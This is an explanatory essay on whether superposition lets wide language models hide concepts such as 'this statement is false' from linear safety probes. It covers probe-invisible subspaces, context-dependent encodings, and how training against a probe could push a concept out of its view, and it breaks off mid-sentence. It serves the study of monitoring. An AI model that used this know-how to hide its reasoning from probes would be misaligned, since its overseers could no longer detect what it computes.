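# Superposition as room to hide computation from probes

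## Features, superposition and probes

A layer of a neural network can represent more properties of the input than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers monitor language models with probes, small classifiers that each use the numbers inside the network to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false. Does a wider model, one with more dimensions per layer, have more places to represent something that a given probe will miss?

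One argument holds that superposition lets a model hide computation from a probe, because spare dimensions leave room to write a concept in a form that the probe's weights do not pick up. The opposing argument is that the model's later layers must be able to read whatever the model acts on, and that a probe can read it too. Both arguments use the same few definitions and the same short calculation about overlapping vectors.

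### Activations and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, the activation h. The width d is the number of dimensions in that vector.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents: that the text is in French, that it mentions a dog, that the last statement is false. Its value zᵢ may be 0 or 1, or a graded quantity such as how positive the sentiment is. The feature direction aᵢ is the vector that the network adds to the activation when the feature is present. Together these give the additive model,

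h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ,

which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used to study superposition, and which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turned into a formal framework. The features themselves need not be simple. A network may need many nonlinear layers to work out that a statement is false, and the formula claims only that the result then enters the activation as one term in a sum.

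For trained networks this is an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds a residual term for whatever the sum leaves out. It also cites quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that span several dimensions. There is also no agreed test for what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with one they called slightly circular, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

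### Superposition

A space of d dimensions holds at most d perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, and activity in one feature will look like faint activity in others. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, along such overlapping directions. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input, because inactive features don't interfere with the others.

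Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a very small network. Its input, x, was a list of synthetic feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network used a matrix W to compress x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a learned offset. Training minimised the squared error of the rebuilt list, with more weight on features designated as more important.

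With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition also appeared as sparsity rose in networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20. It never appeared in a version without the ReLU, which learned only as many features as it had dimensions at any sparsity.

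The pentagon shows why the ReLU matters. If the five directions have length one, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. When a single feature is active at value 1, the readings along the other four directions are therefore 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative offset removes the small positive ones but also shrinks the true value somewhat. Interference is harder to remove when two features are active together. If each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on one input in a hundred.

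These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real ones. The evidence from trained language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which the sum of three neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from other token combinations, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce that pattern, but the experiment did not show that there were more recoverable features than neurons, which the definition of superposition requires.

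### How large the interference is

Suppose all directions have length one, and read feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with aᵢ:

⟨aᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

The first term is the desired value. The remaining sum is the interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own.

We can estimate the size of the reading error by treating the feature directions as random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that aᵢ lies along the first one, the overlap ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is the first coordinate of aⱼ. The squares of the d coordinates of aⱼ add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The overlap is distributed symmetrically around zero, so its mean is zero and its variance is 1/d. If k other features are active at value 1, their contributions are independent, so the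 variances add up to k/d and the typical reading error is √(k/d).

With 50 other features active, the error is about 0.11 at a width of 4,096 and 0.055 at 16,384, against a true value of 0 or 1. Quadrupling the width halves the error if the number of active features stays the same. If the wider model has 200 features active at once instead of 50, the error is back at 0.11. The error therefore depends on both the width and the number of active features, and how much of the extra room a larger model fills is an empirical question.

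Large errors are much rarer than one might expect from the typical figure. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same variance and shows that the chance of interference exceeding a size t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2k). If the threshold sat halfway between the values for an absent and a present feature, an error of 0.5 would be enough to confuse the two. With k = 50 active features, the chance of such an error is at most about 7 in 100,000 at width d = 4,096, and about 3 in 10¹⁸ at d = 16,384.

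Interference can be larger in the worst case than on typical inputs. At width 4,096, a single overlap is about 1/64, but fifty with the same sign add up to 0.78, enough to swamp the reading. A guarantee that covers every combination of active features therefore needs a wider layer than one that covers only typical combinations. Real directions are also not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions, so each helps in reading the other except when a text mentions Christmas in July. The square-root estimate is a baseline for unrelated features and is of little use for related ones.

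### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values, fitted on labelled examples to detect one concept. Its score for an input is w·h + c, where h is the activation, w has one weight for each dimension of h, and c is a constant.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fit a probe in the usual way. For a truth probe, they use pairs of short statements, one true and one false, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps" (false). They run each statement through the model, record the activation of the last token at one layer, and use logistic regression to find the weighted sum of activation values that best predicts the label. A penalty on the squared size of the weights discourages fits that rely on chance patterns in the training examples. For a model of 7 billion parameters,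 the probe has 3,584 weights. They also train a larger kind of probe, which reads every layer at every token and has 100,352 weights on the same model, so a claim that a probe will miss something needs to specify the kind of probe.

A probe's success is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example that has the property than to a random example that lacks it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect probe yields 1. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as the probe's error, so an AUROC of 0.9 is an error of 0.1, meaning the probe ranks one in ten such pairs wrongly.

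AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it averages over whatever test set the researchers chose. If a probe ranks perfectly except on 2% of the positive examples, where it does no better than chance, its AUROC falls only to 0.99. A model that represented a concept differently in a few unusual contexts could therefore barely change the probe's AUROC.

The fitted weights need not point along the feature direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A probe for "cat" reads without error if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction, even though the "cat" direction is not. To read accurately, a probe must overlap little with the *other* features' directions. Fitting can therefore beat the √(k/d) estimate, which assumed a probe pointing along the feature. However, d weights cannot in general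 cancel the overlaps with many more than d other features at once.

Even when a concept has its own direction, the direction fitted to a finite set of contrasting examples may include other factors that happen to vary with the label, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. Using pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide the label reduces this problem.

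A fixed probe keeps its weights when the model or its inputs change, while researchers retrain a refitted probe on the current model's activations. The two can give opposite results on the same network, as a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues shows. It applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to a model's word embeddings and the inverse map to the weights that read them, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged on every input. A probe fitted on the old embeddings now gives meaningless results, but a refitted one can reach the old accuracy. A fixed probe can therefore fail even when the information is still readable and the model has no spare width.

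A probe with 3,584 weights can't be applied to activations of a different width, so comparisons across model sizes always involve refitting. Wu and Wei note that each new model needs its own probe and new labels. A fixed probe can fail only at the width it was fitted to, when developers train the model further or when inputs differ from the labelled examples.

### Stored, readable, used

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse. A feature is stored if some decoder, of any form, can recover information about its value from the activation. It is linearly readable if some linear probe recovers the value to a stated accuracy. The model uses it if changing the feature inside the network changes what the network does. Shi and colleagues rank these as separate levels of claim, each needing its own evidence.

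Even in one dimension, a network can store features that a linear probe reads poorly. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features are each present with probability p, and the network stores them as h = z₁ − z₂. A ReLU decoder recovers the first feature from positive h and the second from negative h. It fails only when both are present, so for rare features it recovers nearly all of the variation in each. The best linear probe explains exactly half of that variation, however rare the features are.

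The choice of accuracy measure matters a good deal here, because a linear probe can estimate a feature's value poorly and still be excellent at detecting whether the feature is present. On the same code with p = 0.01, using h itself as the probe's score for the first feature gives an AUROC of about 0.995, since a high AUROC requires only that inputs with the feature mostly score higher than inputs without it.

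The gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses is better documented. One cause is correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech can score well by detecting frequency. Another cause is that networks make many things readable by accident. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, in suitable random one-layer networks that are untrained, a linear probe can read whether any two input features are both present.

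Showing that a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. It split the probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many rarely active components, and then removed selected features from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The rankings of features by importance to the probe and to the model overlapped by only about 12%.

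Information can also be easiest to read at one layer of a model but affect the output only at a much later one. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's level of expertise was easiest to read at layer 8 of a language model, but changing its representation there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36, where little of the information was still readable. This result comes from one model and 28 synthetic base conversations.

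In image models that count objects, the mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer runs in both directions. Probes in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) recovered the count accurately from object tokens in the final layer, where swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes there found little information about the count. This second finding does not establish that the model used information probes couldn't read, because the swapped tokens may have carried some intermediate signal from which later layers worked out the count, and nobody had fitted a probe for that signal.

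## The case that extra width leaves room to hide

The argument that a wide model can hide a concept from a probe has five steps, and the support for them is uneven:

1. The number of directions available in a layer grows rapidly with its width. This is a theorem.
2. A trained model leaves some of that room spare. For language models this is a conjecture.
3. A network can write the same concept into a layer in more than one way. Simple algebra shows that such encodings exist, but only experiments can show whether trained networks use several for one concept.
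4. A fixed probe responds only to the encodings present in the examples that researchers used to fit it. The algebra here is exact, though correlations between concepts soften it in practice.
5. Further training, or the model's ordinary processing of an unfamiliar input, comes to use an encoding that the probe misses. This is a conjecture.

Joining the steps is itself an inference, because most of the papers behind them address other questions. Lee Sharkey described an early form of the worry in *Circumventing interpretability* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. He considered that a model's reasoning might happen in parts of its activation space that researchers understand poorly.

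### How many directions fit

Suppose the overlap between any two unit directions in a layer of width d, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, may be anywhere from −e to e.

Draw N directions at random. For any one pair, Vompa's tail bound with a single active feature puts the chance of an overlap larger than e at no more than 2·exp(−de²/2). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is fewer than N²/2. The chance that at least one pair breaks the limit cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate pairs (the union bound), so it is less than

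(N²/2) · 2·exp(−de²/2) = N²·exp(−de²/2).

If N is at most exp(de²/4), the right-hand side is at most 1. The chance of failure is then below 1, so some draws must succeed. Therefore, there exists a set of about exp(de²/4) directions with every overlap below e.

With e = 0.1, which allows angles between roughly 84 and 96 degrees, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096 and about 8 × 10⁸ at 8,192. The width is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the number. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives the same formula with a factor for reliability. For a random draw to succeed 99% of the time, N has to be about ten times smaller. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 that such exponentially large sets exist.

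The table gives the formula's results for some language models, using the widths listed in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025).

| Model | Width | Typical overlap of two random directions | Directions guaranteed with every overlap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.036 | about 7 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 28,000 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 5,120 | 0.014 | 360,000 |
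| Llama 2, 70B | 8,192 | 0.011 | 780 million |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 0.009 | 22 trillion |

The larger Llama 2 model has ten times the parameters of the smallest but only twice the width, and doubling the width raises the guarantee from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

The first row shows how loose the formula's lower limit is. It guarantees only 7 directions at width 768, which has room for 768 perpendicular ones, and Luisto reports that practical methods of generating vectors reach somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand. Upper limits are loose too. Dividing the surface of the sphere by the area that each direction needs gives a limit of about 10¹³⁴ directions at width 768, but the same method gives about 10¹¹⁶ for exactly perpendicular directions, when the true maximum is 768.

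Hiding depends more on how hard it is to add one more direction to a layer that already holds many. However the N existing directions are arranged, the chance that a random new one overlaps any of them by more than e is at most 2N·exp(−de²/2), where d is the layer's width. With a million features already in place at width 4,096, that chance is at most about 0.3% for e = 0.1. New directions can therefore be added one at a time until there are at least 390 million. At width 8,192, the figure is about 3 × 10¹⁷.

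### From directions to readable features

Fitting a feature's direction into the space does not guarantee that a decoder can read the feature. Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions is a poor guide to the others. In one of their examples, three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. A ReLU decoder recovers any one of the three features perfectly when it is active alone. When all three are equally active, the directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

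Garg and colleagues worked out how wide a layer must be for linear probes to recover every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k features are active. Their construction keeps each pairwise overlap below e/k, so k active features together contribute an error of less than e. Putting e/k into the formula above gives exp(de²/4k²) features. For a fixed k, the number of linearly readable features also grows exponentially with width, so doubling the width still squares the number in the formula.

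The k² in the denominator limits how many features fit when many are active at once. With five other features active and an allowed error of 0.5, each overlap may be as large as 0.1, and 28,000 features fit at a width of 4,096. With fifty active, each overlap must stay below 0.01, and the same 28,000 features need a width of 409,600 by this method. Garg and colleagues also proved that the required width grows nearly as fast as k² for any choice of feature directions and linear probes, so a better arrangement cannot avoid most of this increase.

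These guarantees cover every combination of active features, but features in typical combinations interfere much less, as the square-root estimate showed. Either way, the first step of the argument is strongest when extra width is used to store more features that are rarely active together. Under the k² rule, doubling the width permits only about 40% more simultaneously active features.

### Is any of the room spare?

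The argument works only if a layer has representational slack, meaning more capacity than its present features and computations need. The amount of slack depends heavily on which kind of capacity one measures.

A layer with 4,096 activation values of 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, while specifying which 50 of 28,000 yes-or-no features are active takes only about 520. But using most of the remaining capacity would require a decoder that could distinguish the smallest differences between values. Linear probes and neurons read weighted sums, in which interference swamps those differences. The relevant spare capacity is therefore what remains after allowing for interference. This is much harder to measure because it requires knowing how many features a model has and how many are active together, and researchers don't agree on a test for what counts as a feature.

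Small networks sometimes leave room unused, because training does not necessarily spread features out to fill the space. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many dimensions as features, where every feature could have had its own perpendicular direction. Some neurons still responded to several features, because random initial weights had placed those features on the same neuron and regularisation or noise during training kept them there.

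The input embeddings of language models, the vectors with which a model begins processing each token, are also far from evenly spread. Luisto measured the overlaps between all pairs of them in thirteen small models, and the average was positive in every model. In GPT-2 small it was 0.27, whereas overlaps between random vectors would average zero, with a typical deviation of 0.036. This crowding shows that counts based on random directions, which describe what would fit in a layer, may be a poor guide to what training puts there. It does not prove that the layer has spare room, because embeddings are not feature directions, and Luisto suggests that most of them are mixtures of a smaller number of underlying directions.

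### Writing a concept in two ways

Suppose a network can write "this statement is false" along either of two nearly perpendicular unit directions, a₁ and a₂. It might use both directions in one of two ways.

In a joint encoding, the network writes the concept along both directions in fixed proportions, contributing z(a₁ + a₂) to the activation, where z is the value of the feature. Because a₁ + a₂ is itself a direction, a joint encoding over any number of directions is a single feature direction in the additive model, and an ordinary probe can find it. A joint encoding becomes a problem for a fixed probe only if the proportions change. A probe with weights (a₁ + a₂)/2 gives the joint encoding a score of 1. If later training removes only the a₁ part, the score falls to about 0.5, which under interference is no longer clearly different from the score for an absent feature.

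The more serious case is a context-dependent encoding, which uses a₁ in some contexts and a₂ in others. If all of a probe's labelled examples come from contexts that use a₁, its weights may point along a₁. Its response to the concept in contexts that use a₂ will then typically be only about 0.016 at a width of 4,096. The probe can therefore miss the concept in an unfamiliar context even if the model has not changed since researchers fit the probe.

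This kind of encoding also adds little interference. Only one of the two directions is active on any input, so the number of active features stays the same and the other features are no harder to read. However, the model needs weights to choose between the directions, and its later weights must respond to both.

When there are only two directions, labelled examples from both contexts solve the problem, because the weights a₁ + a₂ read the concept along either. For r directions the corresponding sum still works, but its weight vector is longer, so its typical interference is √(rk/d) instead of √(k/d). With 50 other features active, the typical interference reaches 0.5 at about 20 directions for a width of 4,096 and about 41 for a width of 8,192. A fitted probe might do better than this sum. Extra width therefore provides more directions in which to write the concept, but it also makes a probe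 that covers many of them more accurate.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models produce identical output scores on every input, an invertible linear map connects their final activations, provided that those activations span all d dimensions and the matrix that turns them into scores has full rank d. A linear probe trained on one model may fail on the other, but refitting it can therefore restore its accuracy, as with the remapped word embeddings in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. The theorem does not extend to middle layers, where later nonlinear processing could turn quite different activations into the same output.

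### What a set of probes cannot see

For a fixed set of linear probes, we can calculate exactly which changes leave every score alone. Stack the weights of k probes as the rows of a matrix W, so that the scores for an activation h are Wh + c. If we add a vector v for which Wv = 0, the scores become

W(h + v) + c = Wh + Wv + c = Wh + c,

exactly as before. Lee and Kondor call the set of all such vectors the probe-invisible subspace. Each probe imposes one linear condition on v, so k probes remove at most k dimensions, and at least d − k remain.

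If a model of width 8,192 has six probes, perhaps for deception and five other concepts, changes in at least 8,186 dimensions, or 99.93% of the total, have no effect on any of the six scores. Lee and Kondor point out that a probe with nearly the same weights as another barely enlarges the visible part of the space, so adding probes for closely related concepts helps less than you would expect from their number.

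Six probes on a model of width 4,096 leave at least 4,090 dimensions (99.85%) unread, but this has very little to do with superposition or scale. A two-dimensional layer with one probe also has a direction the probe can't read. If unread dimensions alone made monitoring hopeless, it would already be hopeless for small models. Extra width matters because it lets a concept occupy one of those dimensions with less interference.

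Ordinary concepts already occupy directions outside the span of a given set of probes. Lee and Kondor fitted probes for eight concepts on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harmful content. They then fitted probes for three concepts they had left out, and measured how much of each new probe's direction lay within the span of the original eight. The fraction was 1.4% for privacy violations, 2.0% for sexually explicit content and 12.4% for harmful content in general.

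These concepts were still detectable even though they lay mostly outside the visible span. Lee and Kondor used activations from the Qwen model to detect the left-out concepts in other models, first with the whole activation and then with only the part visible to the eight probes. For privacy violations, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.68 on a smaller Qwen model and from 0.93 to 0.68 on a Mistral model. Lee and Kondor attribute the remaining signal to correlations between the left-out concepts and the ones with probes. A concept relocated deliberately or by accident might leave similar traces, since lies and threats tend to come with other detectable features, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.68 would be poor.

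The calculation covers only linear probes, which miss some properties even after refitting. Lee and Kondor placed two values, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could detect if the two were equal. The best linear probe was right 50.1% of the time. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply activation values together, was always right. A monitor's blind region therefore depends on the form of its probes as well as their number.

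### Why would a model move a concept there?

The last step of the argument is that computation may actually become hidden from a probe. Ordinary fine-tuning could cause this, because developers usually optimise a model's outputs, and nothing in that objective rewards keeping a concept aligned with a probe's old weights. The concept's direction can drift as long as the later weights that depend on it change to match. The context-dependent encoding described above could also hide a concept, without any further training. The pressure to hide would be strongest if training penalised the model whenever a probe fired, because encoding the concept where the probe couldn't detect it would directly improve the training score.

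A layer with hundreds of millions of free directions has many places to put a concept, but training reaches only the arrangements that its starting point and updates lead to. The weights that read a concept's current direction also tend to keep it there, because moving the concept without changing those weights would damage the model's performance.

### New features may fill the room

The first objection is that a wider model would usually benefit more from storing new features than from storing a second copy of a concept it can already read. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the network used its two dimensions for more features as the inputs became sparser, until it held all five. A language model could use a huge number of further features to predict text, such as those for rare names, technical terms and unusual constructions.

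Scherlis and colleagues made this idea precise in a toy model, which Shi and colleagues review. They assigned each feature a share of the layer, its capacity,

Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes the feature's overlap with itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps add up to 2.5 for each feature, so each has a capacity of 2/5 and the five together use 2, the full width. The total can never exceed d. Training with a squared error gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the least important, and in some conditions those in between share. More width goes to whichever feature reduces the error most.

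By this accounting, a redundant copy has to take its share from a feature that would have been useful. Some experimental evidence supports this.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks of 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, using dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which favours networks that spread each feature over several neurons. More dropout steadily reduced the number of features the networks effectively represented, by up to 50%. The paper proposes that redundant encoding used up capacity and forced out less essential features.

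The same experiment also offers some support for the first position. Larger networks lost fewer features, as one would expect if they had room for both redundancy and features. But dropout pushed these networks toward redundancy, which width alone would not have done.

Extra width may also reduce the overlap between features the model already represents, rather than hold copies or new features. Shi and colleagues describe a theory from Liu and colleagues in which a model already represents most of its features in heavy superposition, and this reduction is the main effect of widening it. The theory predicts that the loss will fall in proportion to 1/d, where d is the width, as the mean squared overlap does. In openly available language models, Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell in proportion to 1/d raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. This match does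 not prove the mechanism, but it suggests that the models were still using additional width, which is hard to reconcile with a large idle reserve.

This objection is weak as a claim about space, because even with a million features at width 4,096, almost every random direction stays within the overlap limit, and a concept needs only one. It is much stronger as a claim about incentives, because it removes the assumption that extra width alone will lead a model to produce alternative encodings. A second encoding must also have some benefit that outweighs its drawbacks.

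### An unseen dimension needs a reader

The other objection is that information written into the invisible subspace can affect what the model does only if a later neuron or attention head depends on that direction. An activation could change along any of the 8,186 dimensions in the example without changing a score, but most such changes correspond to nothing the model ever computes.

Let the rows of R be the weights with which later parts of the model read the layer. A change v goes undetected by the probes and still reaches the rest of the model only if Wv = 0 and Rv ≠ 0. If the later weights respond to changes in s independent dimensions, at least s − k of those dimensions remain after we exclude what k probes can detect. With s = 5,000 and six probes, that leaves at least 4,994. The objection therefore does not show by counting dimensions alone that the invisible subspace is harmless,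 unless later layers read very little of the activation.

But a model can respond to v without using a hidden concept, because pushing an activation in an arbitrary direction will usually change the output somehow. To act on a concealed judgement that a statement is false, the model needs earlier weights that reliably write the judgement along v and later weights that respond to it by producing the relevant behaviour. Those later weights would then extract the concept from the same activation that was available to the probe.

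## The case that what a network uses must be readable

Most of the neurons and attention heads that could respond to a hidden judgement begin by taking a weighted sum of the activation, as a linear probe does. This similarity is the first argument that a probe can read what the network uses. The second is that when many parts of a network need a concept, one shared format takes fewer resources than several.

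### A neuron is a linear probe with a threshold

In a standard neural network layer, each neuron computes

ReLU(w·h + b),

where h is the activation it receives, w holds its incoming weights and b is a constant. Suppose that a neuron responds to the judgement that a statement is false: its output exceeds some level t (at least zero) when the statement is false, and otherwise does not. The ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the output exceeds t exactly when w·h + b does. A linear probe with weights w and constant b therefore classifies every input exactly as the neuron does.

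Many language models rescale each activation to a fixed length before it reaches the neurons. As Vompa points out, this multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't make the feature easier to separate from the others.

In a passage that Garg and colleagues quote, Elhage and colleagues give a reason for networks to represent features linearly. They argue that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it could not do if the feature were represented nonlinearly.

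Interference affects neurons the same way it affects probes. At width 4,096 with 50 other features active, a probe that adds up the directions of a context-dependent encoding can cover about 20 of them, and so can a neuron with the same weights. Better weights might raise the limit, but a probe could use those weights too. A model therefore can't use this kind of encoding to hide a concept from every linear probe while one neuron responds to it reliably.

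A concept that is only weakly readable is also of limited use to the network. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that two features can be encoded so that each is weakly readable, but no single layer can make "both are present" linearly readable. If a model has to combine a concept with others, training should favour keeping it clearly readable.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

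Garg and colleagues calculated how much width a network needs for its features to be readable by weighted sums. They first distinguished linear representation from linear accessibility. Researchers often treat the two as equivalent, but a network can have the first without the second. Linear representation is the additive model, written h = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions aᵢ and z lists the feature values. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ differs from zᵢ by less than a fixed error e.

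Suppose a layer represents m possible features, of which at most k are active on any one input. With no restriction on the decoder, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover all the feature values. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Let h be the observed activation and A the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Among all lists of feature values z′ that satisfy Az′ = h, the decoder outputs the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, this list is the true one whenever at most k features are active.

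This decoder relies on few features being active, and in effect it treats each activation differently. A linear probe applies the same weights to every activation, so it has to keep interference low for all combinations of active features at once. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² log m is enough for this, and that a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

Ignoring constants, with k = 50 active features out of m = 1,000,000, the unrestricted decoder needs a width of about 500. Linear probes need a width of at least about 6,300, and about 35,000 is enough. The constants can be large, however. With an allowed error of 0.5, the earlier construction, which keeps every overlap below e/k, would need a width of about 550,000 instead of 35,000. These figures show how the required width grows, but they are a poor guide to how many features a particular model can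 hold.

### Why linear probes need more width

The proof that linear probes need so much width uses a table whose entry ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is how strongly probe i responds to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to detect its own feature, and the other entries are interference.

1. Every entry is an inner product of two vectors with d components, so the table has rank at most d. That is, every row is a weighted sum of at most d of the rows.
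2. A theorem by Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair in which the probe for one responds to the other by more than e/k.
3. Draw a point for each feature and a line between every such pair. No large group of points is free of lines, and by Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, there must then be many lines. At least one probe responds by more than e/k to at least 2k other features.
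4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. When exactly those k features are active, their contributions add up to an error larger than e, so the probe fails.

The k² comes from the second step, because the rank in Alon's theorem grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted interference, which is e/k. The remaining steps are necessary because a single response of that size would be harmless, and an error of e requires k of them on one probe.

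Garg and colleagues extended the result to features that are either present or absent. Each probe then only has to score above its own threshold when its feature is present, rather than estimate a value. The required width is still at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided k is less than √m (1,000 in the example). Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to each probe barely helps, because whenever such a probe classifies correctly, the weighted sum inside it does too.

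The theorem supports the case for readability on this point, because a neuron is a linear probe with a constant and an activation function added. If a layer packs its features too densely for linear probes to read them all, the next layer's neurons can't pick them all out one by one either.

### Typical inputs

These worst-case guarantees hold for even the rarest combinations of 50 active features. Vompa instead considered random feature directions. A layer width of order k log m is then enough for linear probes to work, with high probability, on any one given combination.

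| Decoder | Inputs covered | Width, ignoring constants | With k = 50 and m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Every combination | k log(m/k) is enough | 500 |
| Linear probes | Every combination | k² log m is enough | 35,000 |
| Linear probes | Every combination | (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | 6,300 |
| Linear probes | A given combination, with high probability | k log m is enough | 690 |

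For a given combination of active features, linear probes need only slightly more width than the unrestricted decoder needs for all combinations. Including the constants, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 7,600 for reading all million features to within 0.5 with 99% probability, and about 2,100 for reading a single feature. Vompa also simulated random directions with up to 4,096 features, 24 of them active at once. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached the rate predicted by assuming normally distributed interference.

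The k² bound shows that when a layer is too narrow, at least one feature is unreadable on at least one combination of features. It doesn't show that any particular concept is unreadable, and a monitor usually needs to read only a few. A network could keep one concept readable by giving it a direction perpendicular to everything else and crowding the other features into the remaining dimensions. The bound is therefore weak evidence that networks hide computation under ordinary conditions. It would matter more if something pushed the model towards unusual combinations.

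### Decoding over several layers

Several layers together can decode activations that no linear probe can. One method is to read every feature with a weighted sum and keep the strongest readings as a first estimate. The layers then subtract those features' contributions from the activation, read what is left to correct the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose 50 active features each overlap by 0.01 with the direction for "this statement is false", all with the same sign. A probe along that direction gives a score of 0.5 even when the judgement is absent, which is half the score the judgement alone would produce. A decoder that has identified the 50 features can subtract 50 × 0.01 to bring the score back to zero. A linear probe can't do this in general, because the right correction depends on which features are active.

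Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out iterative decoding of this kind, and concludes that language models can pack features too densely for linear decoding. This is the best theoretical support here for representational slack, since it suggests that the model may be able to use some spare room that a linear probe cannot read. But the proof shows only that such weights exist, and training may not find them. Shi and colleagues point out that the guarantees for sparse decoding also need suitable feature directions, which one would have to check in a trained network.

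Training may also favour codes that tolerate small errors. Vompa compares a sum of feature directions with a code that lists the active features' index numbers and values. The list only needs a width proportional to k, but a slight error in one index can make it refer to an unrelated feature. Such jumps would make gradient-based training very difficult, though Vompa doesn't rule it out. In a sum of directions, a small error in the activation changes each reading only slightly.

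Even if a model decodes a concept over several layers, the result has to appear at some layer. Suppose a layer stores a judgement in a dense form, the next few layers decode it, and a neuron responds to it. A linear probe at that neuron's input can read the judgement, although a probe several layers earlier may not. Depth can therefore hide a concept from a probe at a particular layer, but a monitor that reads every layer, as Wu and Wei's larger probes do, has a better chance of finding it.

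Monitors can also use iterative decoding. Vompa built a sparse autoencoder that refines its estimates over several learned steps, and reports that it recovers features beyond the limits of linear decoding. It is unclear how much a small network could recover in general, and Garg and colleagues leave open both the study of two-layer decoders and the question of how several layers might use linear representations together.

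### A probe can point away from its feature

The probe for "cat" described earlier worked without pointing along the "cat" direction. Garg and colleagues showed that a probe and its feature can even be almost perpendicular. Start with m + 2 nearly perpendicular unit vectors: c₁ to cₘ, one for each feature, and two extra vectors p and q. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq,

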